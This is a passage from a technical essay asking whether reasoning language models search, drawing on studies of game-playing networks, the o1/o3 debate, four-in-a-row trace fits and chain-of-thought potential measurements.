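steps. That is 5 steps for five layers and 129 for ten. For the 40 layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the formula gives more than 100 billion, so the number of layers would hardly be a limit.

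But these results show only what a network could compute with the right weights, and training may not find those weights. When Saparov and colleagues increased the size of the graphs, fewer of their training runs succeeded, until almost none did. Larger networks did not solve the problem. Letting the network write out a depth-first search reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still had difficulty with larger graphs. These were very small networks trained from scratch, and the researchers acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

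Training data may account for some failures of this kind. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs with a diameter of up to 3^L. If most of the training graphs are within that limit, the network learns the correct algorithm. Training on graphs beyond the limit makes it more likely to learn a shortcut based on how many connections each point has. This probably doesn't explain the results of Saparov and colleagues, because eight layers should be more than enough for graphs with a few dozen points.

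Ma and Sojoudi are more optimistic about written search. They proved that a two-layer transformer can learn to write out depth-first searches and apply the method to new graphs. But they fixed the first layer in advance and trained the second on relabelled copies of one carefully chosen graph. Saparov and colleagues' networks had to learn everything, which may be why those networks had more trouble.

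A more basic reason not to apply the doubling result to reasoning in general is that the prompt in all these studies of search within the layers lists the whole graph, so the network can work on the far end of a path before connecting it to the start. A chess position or a theorem doesn't come with a list of everything that could follow from it, and a question in the 24 game includes none of the intermediate states. In these cases the network would have to generate each state from the one before, so the depth of its search would probably grow only in proportion to the number of layers. The chess results are consistent with this, since the signal was already faint at the seventh move in a network of 15 layers.

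Width is a constraint too. Ma and Sojoudi's construction needs vectors whose length grows in proportion to the number of points in the graph, which is manageable for a small graph but impossible for a graph of every position a game could reach.

### What carries over to reasoning models

The Sokoban result applies best to reasoning models because the agent, like them, learned from rewards. It developed a way to extend, prune and compare plans without being given examples of them. So reinforcement learning on final answers could plausibly produce some internal search in a language model. The Leela result is less useful here because Leela learned from tree searches, but it shows that a transformer can look ahead without writing anything.

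The main difference is that the Sokoban agent feeds its hidden state back into its first layer, so it can keep extending a half-finished plan. Coconut and the model that Cui and Ye studied do something similar. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can read earlier tokens' results only from the layer below it. If a partial result first appears in layer 30, later tokens can use it only from layer 31 upwards. Only the chosen token goes back into the first layer, and one token can't hold a whole set of competing plans.

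Order also matters, because a token in a language model can draw only on the tokens before it. In Leela, every square can draw on every other square, and Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead construction relies on the same unrestricted access. The language model's restriction may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because Saparov and colleagues also tried networks with it and found that they had about as much difficulty with larger graphs as networks without it.

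The game networks also had a much narrower task. Bush and colleagues' agent trained for 250 million steps on Sokoban alone, with the board always in the same format. A language model would have to recognize from the text that a problem calls for search, then represent the problem's states and moves. Saparov and colleagues cite some evidence of shallow search inside ordinary language models, but it is far less detailed than what researchers now know about the Sokoban agent.

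A long search that runs entirely inside an ordinary reasoning model therefore seems unlikely. More plausibly, the model looks a few steps ahead in its activations and uses the text to extend the search and keep track of it. The Countdown network that Qin and colleagues trained with one intermediate step removed worked roughly this way. If so, "I don't think 22 works" in the 24 example could rest on more than the two attempts in the text, though the model probably would not have checked all 48 possible continuations.

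## The third view: a trained policy with no search tree

On the third view, a reasoning model is only a policy. Given the question and the text so far, it produces the continuation that training has made probable. Training favored whatever tended to come before correct answers, which on hard questions included checks, second thoughts and fresh starts. The model writes "wait, let me try something else" because training made those words probable at that point, as it did for the rest of the text. It never holds several alternatives, assigns them values and chooses between them by value.

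The coin player who always leaves a multiple of three is following a policy of this kind. Anyone who holds the third view has to explain how a policy could become good enough for hard mathematics without looking ahead. The best answer comes from game-playing networks, but the argument began with two OpenAI products.

### The dispute over o1 and o3

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept the chains of thought hidden. It published a graph showing that accuracy on competition mathematics rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for answering. Search programs also improve with more compute, so many people suspected that o1 contained one. That dispute is no longer current, because OpenAI has long since replaced these models and DeepSeek-R1 has shown how well a model can reason with a single chain of thought.

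In a lecture that autumn, Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, set out four candidate mechanisms, with points for and against each:

| Candidate | How it would work | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains of thought and train on those that succeed | Simple, and it had worked before | No evidence that it teaches planning or correction; an inefficient way to search |
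| Process rewards | Rate the individual steps and use the ratings to guide the sampling | Guidance along the way helps | Perhaps not enough for planning; writer and rater have to merge into one chain |
| Search, as in AlphaZero | Let a search program find good chains, then train the network on them | A proven success in games | Complex, and costly to keep many unfinished chains open; OpenAI's comments pointed elsewhere |
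| Learning to correct | Start from a failed chain, find a correction and train on the whole sequence | Teaches correction, and leaves a single model | Complex training, little evidence |

These accounts mainly describe training. A developer could use a search program to produce training data and then ship a network that answers without running a search program. Rush and Ritter describe this under the heading "From Tree to Stream", where the tree's several paths become one linear text with the mistakes left in. Their example is *Stream of Search*, whose Countdown networks learned from such texts.

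Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the newsletter Interconnects, first guessed that o1 also searched while answering. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, he suggested that it generated several candidates for each reasoning step, rated them itself and continued from the best. He cited the graph, published traces that went back over earlier steps, and the price. The preview version cost $60 per million output tokens, although he thought the model was no bigger than GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. Generating parallel candidates that the user never saw would explain the high price.

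Even if this guess had been right, o1 would not have searched as MuZero does. Lambert later summarized the guessed method as a search of depth one, which would have made each choice without looking further ahead, however good the ratings were.

In December 2024, Lambert argued the opposite case in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. He showed how OpenAI could have drawn its graph for answering compute with a model that only writes one chain at a time:

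1. Sample several answers to every question.
2. Group the answers by how many tokens the model used.
3. Plot the average score of each group against its length.

If longer chains succeed more often, the curve rises. Lambert also proposed that training on checkable answers had produced the model's habit of rechecking its work. His own team had seen something like it while training Tulu 3 with rewards for outcomes only. When they trained the model for longer than was useful, it began to write "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain. On this account, the search takes place during training, as reinforcement learning tries out many chains and reinforces the ones that work. Lambert did allow for some help along the way, such as a second model that finds where a failed chain went wrong and has the first model continue from there.

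OpenAI's staff had been describing o1 in similar terms. According to Tibor Blaho's summary of a September 2024 Q&A with developers, the team called it a model and "not a 'system'". OpenAI (2024) wrote in o1's system card that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason using a chain of thought. Hunter Lightman, who worked on o1, had doubted that he would ever see a model that only predicts one token after another backtrack. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he recalled reading early traces in which the model got stuck, wrote that something was wrong and took a step back.

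The argument started again with o3. In December 2024, a preview version scored 75.7% on a hidden set of puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark for adapting to unfamiliar tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times the compute. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet, who created the benchmark, conjectured that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, guided by some evaluator model, in a way "perhaps not too dissimilar to AlphaZero-style Monte-Carlo tree search". That would account for the tens of millions of tokens o3 could use on one task.

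The figures in the same post allow a simpler explanation, that the model wrote each sample as a separate chain. OpenAI ran the preview with 6 samples per task and then with 1,024. Dividing the total tokens by the number of tasks and samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both cases. On a second, public set of puzzles, the samples were shorter with the larger budget. So the extra compute went into more attempts, not longer ones, as we would expect from separate chains. The system still had to pick one answer from all those attempts, but a majority vote would be enough.

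On the day of the announcement, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote that o1 was "just an LLM trained with RL" and that o3 came from scaling up the same training (reported in Kowatek, *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*). Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind went further and called combining search with current reinforcement learning a dead end.

In notes later added to its post, ARC Prize corrected the costs and explained that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 is a different version from the one tested. The released model scored 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings, according to The Decoder. This leaves Chollet's conjecture about the preview unresolved. DeepSeek's experience is indirect evidence against it, since R1's developers listed MCTS among their unsuccessful attempts, as Sebastian Raschka notes. In September 2025, OpenAI's Mostafa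 Rohaninejad said that its system had solved all 12 problems of a programming contest with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also said that the system had selected which answers to submit, so it may have produced more than one per problem.

These statements make it likely that o1 and its successors answered without an external search program, but they don't establish the third view. A model that is "just an LLM trained with RL" could still search in its text, as the Countdown language models in *Stream of Search* did. Longer chains would then score better because they contain more search.

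### What visit counts have to do with policies

A more technical argument starts from the visit counts that MuZero's MCTS produces, which amount to a new policy. Grill and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that these counts approximate the solution of a fairly simple optimization problem.

Let π be the policy before the search (the prior), q(a) the value that the search has found for move *a*, and *y* any candidate for the new policy. The search in AlphaZero and MuZero approximates the *y* that maximizes

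Σ q(a) y(a) − λ × KL(π, y)

where

KL(π, y) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / y(a) )

λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

The first sum is the expected value of playing according to *y*. The second term is a penalty for departing from the prior. It is zero when *y* equals π, and it grows without limit as *y* approaches zero for any move that the prior allows, so every such move keeps some probability. The weight λ depends on the number of simulations N, the number of moves |A| and the exploration constant *c*. As N grows, λ shrinks roughly like 1/√N, so the values count for more relative to the prior.

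The exact solution is

π̄(a) = λ π(a) / (α − q(a))

with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the MuZero example, the prior gives move A 0.7 and move B 0.3, their values are 0.40 and 0.55, and *c* is 1.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, I assume the values stay the same throughout the search. With 50 simulations, λ is 0.17 and α is 0.648. A then gets 0.17 × 0.7 / (0.648 − 0.40) = 0.48, and B gets 0.17 × 0.3 / (0.648 − 0.55) = 0.52.

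| Simulations | λ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the prior) | | 70% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 59% | 41% |
| 50 | 0.17 | 48% | 52% |
| 800 | 0.04 | 19% | 81% |

The last two rows agree with the visit counts that MuZero's formula produces. Grill and colleagues explain that this happens because the selection formula always picks the move for which one more visit would increase the objective fastest, so the visit shares move towards the optimum. If the optimum stayed fixed, no share would differ from it by more than (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N), which is about 2 percentage points for two moves and 50 simulations.

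The third view is attractive because training can solve a problem of this form too. Reinforcement learning for language models often maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that the usual penalty swaps the two policies inside KL. With this penalty, the best policy is proportional to π(a) × exp(q(a)/λ). In the example, this gives B a probability of 51% with the λ for 50 simulations and 93% with the λ for 800. The probabilities shift in much the same way as in search, but training makes the shift once, in the weights, so the model needs no simulations when it answers.

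DeepSeek-R1's training samples several traces and reinforces the better ones. If we count a whole trace as one action, this resembles a search one step deep with reliable values.

But the formula takes the values q as given. MuZero uses the tree to find q(a) from the states below *a*. Grill and colleagues explain how a search turns values into move probabilities at the root, but not how to get the values without looking ahead. Their improved version of AlphaZero, which uses the exact solution in place of the visit counts, still builds a tree. A policy network can store the results of searches for positions it has trained on, but for a new position it has to generalize from those results or compute something equivalent.

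In *Language Models as Implicit Tree Search*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models. They start from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without reinforcement learning. They train a second language model alongside the first and claim that the second model's policy is asymptotically equivalent to an AlphaZero-like search. In their experiments, the method did better than language models with MCTS on mathematical reasoning and planning.

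This result does not prove that ordinary reasoning models search. The equivalence holds for an extra model trained with a special objective, and "asymptotic" means that it holds in a limit, which a model with finite training may be far from reaching. The equivalence is also between policies, and a memorised rule can produce the same policy as a search. If anything, the result favours the third view, because it describes a network that would give a search's answers without running the search.

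### Strong chess without a tree

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess without search. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). That is a very strong rating, though Miłosz and colleagues warn that it depends on the opponents. Against other chess programs, the same network was rated 2299. Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, which do search, were rated 3444 and 3652 on a leading computer chess list in April 2026, but ratings from different pools aren't directly comparable.

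Ruoss and colleagues' network estimates a value for every legal move and plays the move with the best one. It is like the impatient player in the coin game, who looks one step ahead, but its value estimates are excellent. The coin player would not have needed a tree either if its estimate had been +1 for leaving a multiple of three and −1 for anything else. A deeper search has less to correct when the estimate is more accurate.

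The strongest network of this kind does not use even the one-step comparison. Like the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, it is a policy network from the Leela project that learned from tree searches. Miłosz and colleagues trained it further through self-play, with no tree search during this training or in play. They added a penalty for departing from the original policy, with the two policies in the same order as in Grill and colleagues' formula. After about 2,000 training steps, the network solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and 81% of the positions with a forced mate in four, up from 77%. Its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly.

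In this experiment, almost all the gains came on puzzles that the original network had nearly solved. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the right move was already its second choice, and training moved it up. Training recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%, because a policy learns only from the moves it tries. Tree search partly remedies this, because its exploration bonus eventually sends simulations to moves with a low prior probability.

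Without any penalty, self-play training did worse on longer mates. The network became more likely to find short mates, but its chance of producing a complete mate in five fell to 7% of its original value. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest gains on puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points in play, which means an expected score of only about 18% against its former self. A high score on problems that seem to require calculation is therefore poor evidence of general strength, and inferring a search from such scores alone would be risky.

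The chess results may not carry over to reasoning models, for two reasons. First, all these networks began by imitating a stronger and slower teacher, which a model that learns from checked answers doesn't have. Second, a single pass may still involve search, since Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside a Leela network. "Without search" in these papers means without a search program. The third view also requires that the network not look ahead internally, and strong play can't establish that.

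How much a policy can absorb also seems to depend on the task. MuZero played Atari almost as well with a single simulation as with many, but searching improved its Go play a great deal. Noam Brown, another of o1's developers, said on the Sequoia podcast that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, was noticeably worse than the best humans if it had to move instantly. Language models that reason about chess in words still play worse than the small searchless network. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, no such model was known to have reached competition level that way as of April 2026.

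### Solving a combination by constraints

Perhaps both sides are wrong to treat search as the normal way to solve a hard problem. *Reasoning is not search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people often keep working out what properties a solution must have until only one move is left. Its example is a combination from one of the writer's own online games.

He had Black, was short of time and had less material than his opponent. A rook and a bishop were aimed at the pawn on g2, in front of White's king, but the rook's line was about to close, because White could put a bishop on g3. He had to act at once, and he describes his decisions roughly as follows:

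| Decision | White's reply that he had to prevent | Ruled out | Played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to move the other rook, which blocked his bishop | Queen checks on h3, then bishop to g3 | Most rook moves | Rook to h5, as a sacrifice |
| How to capture on g2 | Bishop to g3 | Capturing with the bishop | Rook takes g2 |
| Where to move that rook, uncovering a check from the bishop | Pawn blocks the check on f3 | Most rook moves | Rook takes the pawn on f2 |
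| Where to move it when the same chance returned | Rook blocks on f3, protected by the queen | All moves but one | Rook to g4, cutting off the queen |

White put a rook on f3 anyway, and the bishop took it with checkmate. The author finds it striking that this involved so little tree search, even though chess is well suited to it.

His example contains more search than he allows. Every constraint in the table is a reply by White that he had to foresee, and he rejected moves because of what those replies would lead to. For the first decision, he names three rook moves that stop the queen's check from working, and he rejects one of them because White could still give up the queen for a rook and a bishop. (He gives no reason for rejecting the third, rook to d3.) He therefore had alternatives, predicted and judged their consequences, and returned to the same position to consider another move.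 A position two steps away changed his choice, so the search wasn't myopic. By the five marks, this is a tree search with very few nodes.

A commenter on the post makes a related objection. Chess programs have long used alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves once it is clear that they can't affect the result. If a program also looks at the best moves first, little of the tree is left to search. The author replies that he has implemented alpha-beta pruning himself, and that people instead narrow down the options by finding structure that is specific to the problem and perhaps new, whereas programs need orders of magnitude more search.

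The number of positions examined is a weak criterion for search, though. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, almost 900 times as many. AlphaZero was still searching, and it won their match without losing a game. A person who examines a dozen well-chosen positions could also be searching, just with far fewer positions.

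The author makes a stronger case about where the constraints come from. Once he saw that everything depended on keeping the line to g2 open, he could dismiss most of the rook moves together, without imagining each one. MuZero has no step like that. Its policy may give all those moves a low probability, but its search handles them one at a time. A description of reasoning that mentions only nodes and values would leave out the most useful thing he did. But he wrote his account a couple of months after the game, and it includes only the thoughts he was aware of. Trained intuition, like that of a policy network, may have suggested the good candidates.

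The post also quotes Russell and Norvig's textbook, where they write that general methods for constraint problems can often handle far larger problems than general search methods. But those methods usually combine inference with search. In Sudoku, if a cell has only one possible digit left, the solver fills it in by inference alone, without considering alternatives or ever having to take the digit back. When every open cell has at least two possible digits, the solver guesses one, follows the consequences and undoes the guess if they lead to a contradiction.

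The 24 game works the same way. Someone who has to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13 can start from the end. Since 24 is 4 × 6, it is enough to make a 4 and a 6, and 13 − 9 and 10 − 4 do that. This takes a few seconds and avoids nearly all of the 1,152 paths. Starting from 3 × 8 fails, because the only pair that makes 3 is 13 and 10, and the remaining 9 and 4 can't make 8. A solver who tried 3 × 8 first would have to go back and try 4 × 6, so even here there is a small tree.

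Reasoning by constraints is therefore not enough to defend the third view in general, but it offers another explanation for the traces that went straight to a solution in this game. It is also possible, and harder to rule out, that a model has learned to write "no" after a certain number of attempts and to start again after a "no", whether or not the numbers on that branch could still have made 24.

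## Do the branches a model writes decide its answer?

A model could write out a correct tree and then choose its answer without using the tree. This would not count as tree search, because the fifth mark requires that a different result deeper in the tree could have changed the choice. Researchers can test whether the choice depends on the tree by comparing the trees in many traces with the choices that followed, or by altering a trace and having the model answer again.

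Chen and colleagues did both in their study of four-in-a-row. Their results are the most direct evidence that a model can write out a search and leave most of it unused.

### The game and the trees

Two players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. A piece can go on any empty square, whereas in Connect Four it drops to the lowest empty square in its column. The team chose this game partly because chess and Go are so common in training data that a model might play them from memory.

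Each pair of the 27 models played four games, 1,404 in all. At every turn, the model received the rules and the position as a line of text and replied with a row and a column. The 14 models with readable traces played in 1,092 of these games and produced 9,696 traces.

GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree, with the model's candidate moves at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, and so on. It had to include moves that the model rejected at once, but leave out squares that the model mentioned only to describe the board. A simple program that collects coordinates can't make this distinction. It found 18.1 coordinates per trace, while a human reader counted 6.3 moves under consideration. On 140 traces that a person had transcribed by hand, GPT-5's trees scored 0.956 out of 1 for similarity to the person's, and three quarters matched exactly. Accuracy fell somewhat with depth, but GPT-5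 wrongly added about as many deep moves as it missed.

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, also wrote larger trees and won more games at its high effort setting than at medium. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence for search because the weights were the same at both settings. The result shows that more deliberation helps, but a higher setting can lengthen the whole trace, not only the tree.

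The trees were shallow. The longest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies across models (a ply is one move by one player), and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. The team then used a regression to predict each model's win rate from its average breadth and depth. Greater breadth predicted a higher win rate (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025), but depth did not significantly predict win rate once breadth was taken into account (coefficient −0.015, p = 0.82). This result can't rule out a modest benefit from depth, because the regression has few data points and breadth and depth tend to rise together.

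### How far ahead people look

For comparison, Chen and colleagues cite a depth of 4 to 6 plies for people playing the same game. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated that figure from players' moves in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. They wrote a search program that evaluates positions by simple patterns, follows the most promising line first, prunes poor branches and sometimes overlooks a pattern. They adjusted the program to match each player's moves as closely as possible, then measured the trees it built. In games between 40 people, the program predicted 41% of the moves.

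Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that their depth estimate contradicts what the players reported and is higher than earlier studies found. Their program often keeps searching after its decision has settled, and the estimate fell when they added a rule for stopping early. The program also plans later moves more loosely than the first few.

The two studies also define depth differently. For people, it is the length of the line of best play for both sides, while for language models it is the length of the longest line of any kind. The line of best play can't be longer than the longest line in the same tree, so using the human definition for the models would make them look shallower, if anything. But the human trees are meant to include thoughts that a player never put into words, while the trees from traces leave out anything a model worked out in its activations. The numbers therefore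 show that models write shallow trees, but not how far ahead they look in total.

Chen and colleagues also write that human expertise comes mainly from deeper search. The earlier study's results are more mixed. Over five sessions, 30 players gained about 90 rating points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. In another experiment, players with more time per move planned more deeply but did not play better, possibly because they also overlooked more patterns.

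### Four ways to choose a move

To find out how the models use their trees, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for choosing a move from a tree. All four use the same value estimate *h*, which counts each side's pairs, threes and fours in a row and adds a term for pieces near the center. They fitted the weights of these features separately for each language model.

Suppose a trace considers two moves, A and B, and two replies to each. All values are from the point of view of the player choosing between A and B:

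```
Present position
├── A, looks worth 0.6
│   ├── reply 1, leaving 0.5
│   └── reply 2, leaving −0.3
└── B, looks worth 0.4
    ├── reply 1, leaving 0.4
    └── reply 2, leaving 0.2
```

The *myopic* rule sets V(s) = h(s) for the state after each first move, without using the replies. It ranks A first, by 0.6 to 0.4.

The *full-tree* rule is the minimax rule from the coin game. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player, so A is worth −0.3, B is worth 0.2, and B is the better choice.

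The *discount* rule mixes the two. If the opponent is to move at *s*, it sets

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ × (the smallest V(s′))

and if the player is to move, it uses the largest V(s′) instead. The discount factor γ lies between 0, which gives the myopic rule, and 1, which gives the full-tree rule. In the example:

- V(A) = (1 − γ) × 0.6 + γ × (−0.3) = 0.6 − 0.9γ
- V(B) = (1 − γ) × 0.4 + γ × 0.2 = 0.4 − 0.2γ

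The two are equal when 0.7γ = 0.2, so the preference switches from A to B at γ ≈ 0.29.

The *no-tree* rule applies *h* to every legal move without using the trace. If *h* gave a third move C a value of 0.7, the rule would select it even though C does not appear in the trace.

Real choices vary, so each rule turns its values into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(V(a)) / Σ exp(V(b))

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A |
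|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.40 | 55% |
| Discount, γ = 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 53% |
| Discount, γ = 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 50% |
| Full-tree | −0.30 | 0.20 | 38% |

The best rule is the one that gives the highest probability to the moves a model played. We can find it by comparing rules across thousands of positions, since one position isn't enough.

### The myopic rule fits best

Chen and colleagues could fit the rules to 13 of the 14 models (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had too few usable trees). The myopic rule fitted all 13 better than the full-tree rule and predicted more of their moves. On turns where only one rule predicted the model's move, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search was essential for predicting people's choices.

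The fitting method can distinguish the two rules. The team generated artificial moves with each rule and checked whether the rule that generated them fitted them better than the other rule did. It did for all 13 models with the full-tree rule and for 12 with the myopic rule.

The trees still helped predict moves, because the myopic rule also did better than the no-tree rule. The difference was largest for models that considered only a few moves. These models seem to make much of their decision when they pick which moves to write about.

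The word "myopic" can mislead here, because *h* also counts the opponent's threats. Three black pieces in a row are visible on the current board, but they matter because Black can add a fourth on the next turn. A player who gives such threats a large weight will reject many of the same moves as a player who considers the opponent's reply. The weight of the opponent's threats relative to the model's own was the only fitted parameter that predicted winning. So the better players took the opponent's next move into account, even if they needed no tree to do so.

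A more serious worry is that *h* may be bad at judging deeper positions. Backing up bad values would then make predictions worse, even if a model did use its own, better judgments of those positions. The team therefore kept only the center feature and replaced the patterns with 14 generic counts of how many pieces each side has in a line of four squares. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models, but γ was no longer zero for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort (0.21), DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking (0.23) and GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort (0.44). In the example above, a player with γ = 0.44 would prefer B, so for that last model the replies may well have changed some choices.

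The minimax rule also assumes that the written tree is complete. If a trace mentions only a weak reply to A, the full-tree rule overrates A. A player who knew that the list of replies was incomplete would rely on it less, and this caution would show up as myopia in the fit.

### Deleting parts of the trace

The fits only show a correlation between trees and moves, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with its role, the candidate move it belonged to, and the depth of every move considered in it. They then deleted certain paragraphs, gave the rest back to the model that wrote the trace, and had it choose again.

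| What they deleted | Share of moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| The paragraphs announcing the final decision | 0.0 to 2.1% |
| Those and the largest branch about another move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Those and the branch about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, with the depth-1 paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, with the depth-2 paragraphs also restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

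The third row is good evidence that the trace affects the model's choice. Deleting the branch about the chosen move often changed the move, while deleting another large branch almost never did. Even without the branch about the chosen move, the models still chose that move in about 40 to 68% of cases, perhaps because the trace still included the opening description of the board and its threats.

The claim that depth doesn't matter is based on the last two rows. Restoring the paragraphs about first moves brought back the original choice almost every time, so the deeper paragraphs could have had little further effect.

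But a depth-1 paragraph can contain the result of a deeper search. The team restored every paragraph in which the model discussed only first moves. These include verdicts such as "(2,4) looks strongest" and comparisons of several candidates, even if the model reached its conclusion by following each candidate for three plies. In the coin game, a reader would still take one coin if the team deleted "taking two leaves two, and then the opponent takes both" but restored "so taking one is best".

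The team also closed the chain of thought after the edit and allowed at most 64 tokens for the move, so the models couldn't reconsider. The experiment therefore shows that a model doesn't need to reread its deeper lines once the verdict is in the text, but not how the model reached that verdict. To test that, the team would have had to delete a deep line and let the model rewrite everything after it.

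This objection does not affect the fits. If the models had reached their verdicts by minimax over the deeper lines, their moves would have followed the backed-up values, whichever paragraph stated the verdict. The case for myopia therefore rests mostly on the fits, which depend on *h*. Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that these models choose by minimax over the trees they write, but the deeper lines could still have a smaller or less orderly influence.

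The finding also comes from only one game, four-in-a-row, where the answer is just a first move, so a model can write a long line of play and ignore it. The 24 game requires the whole path as the answer, so a model can't answer until it reaches the end of a branch. The finding probably applies most to other games and to plans with delayed consequences, and least to puzzles where the search ends as soon as it finds a solution.

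### Why a model might ignore its own look-ahead

Chen and colleagues suggest three reasons why the models ignore the deeper lines. Attention may not be able to pass values back up a tree scattered over a long text. The models may have learned to react to obvious threats instead of comparing the ends of lines. Or ignoring the deeper lines may be sensible, because a model's predictions get less reliable the further ahead it looks.

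The third reason has a parallel in MuZero, whose prediction errors also grow with depth. In the example, the full-tree player avoids A because one reply leaves a value of −0.3. If the model has lost track of a piece by that reply, the −0.3 is the value of a board that could never arise, and A may be the better move. The team suggests this explanation but did not test it. If it is right, models that keep better track of the board should have a higher γ.

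As for why a model would write lines it doesn't use, the team points out that nothing forces it to stop, because people lose time and effort to useless deliberation and these models do not. DeepSeek-R1's training fits this explanation, since it reinforces every line in a successful trace, even if the line contributed nothing.

### How each part of a chain changes the chance of success

Mathematics has no move to predict at every turn, but researchers can measure how likely a model is to reach the right answer from any point in its trace. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call this the potential of a partial chain:

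pot(c) = the probability that the final answer is correct, given the question and the partial chain *c*

To estimate the potential, the researchers cut the trace at some point, have the model finish it 128 times, and take the fraction of answers that are correct. If 32 are correct, the potential is 0.25. This is a value estimate for the text so far, but the researchers calculate it and the model never receives it.

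Bachmann and colleagues prove that the potential, averaged over all chains that end in the right answer, never falls from one token to the next. Individual chains are much less orderly. The table shows how often successful chains had certain features, on problems the model did not always solve from a 2024 American mathematics competition.

| Model | Steady rise | Flat until a late jump | Sharp drop | Sharp rise |
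|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 0% | 18% | 36% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 15% | 10% | 41% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 5% | 40% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 6% | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 14% | 9.5% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 20% | 5% | 40% |

In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B had to find the best dimensions for a box. It tried a standard inequality that gives only a rough bound here, and the potential dropped sharply. It then stated that two sides had to be equal and found the root of a cubic equation, and the potential rose after each step. The branches did matter in this trace, because the wrong one made failure more likely.

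According to the paper, reasoning models go off on such tangents more often than other models. The figures for the Qwen family support this, but Llama-3.1-70B, which is not a reasoning model, had more than twice as many sharp drops as Qwen3-32B.

A drop in potential in the middle of a bad branch is unsurprising, since even a good searcher could get stuck there. It would be more interesting to measure the potential just after the model gives up on the branch. If the model can return to an earlier node, the potential should return to its level before the branch or slightly higher, because the model has one fewer wrong option to try. The figures in the table don't separate the potential during a bad branch from the potential just after it.

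The late jumps are the clearest cases where the written reasoning contributes nothing to the answer. In one, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long chain that looked relevant, but the potential stayed flat throughout. The model then gave the correct answer, 80, but wrote that its reasoning didn't support it. Late jumps were rarer in the larger model of each family, and Qwen3-32B had none.

Bachmann and colleagues also gave Qwen3-0.6B the beginnings of chains written by stronger models. The first 20% of a chain was enough to improve its accuracy considerably on questions it had failed before, even when the chain came from a different developer's model. The content of the text must therefore account for some of the improvement, since a small model could hardly benefit from another model's private code.

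### Which sentences matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that change the outcome, using a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. They studied one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

They measured importance in two ways. In the forced-answer method, they interrupted the model before and after a sentence and made it answer at once. In the resampling method, they let the model continue freely 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, keeping only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two distributions of answers:

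importance = Σ p′(a) log( p′(a) / p(a) )

where p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer *a* with the sentence, and p′(a) is the share without it. If 80% of the continuations are correct with the sentence and 30% without it, and the rest all give the same wrong answer, the importance is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

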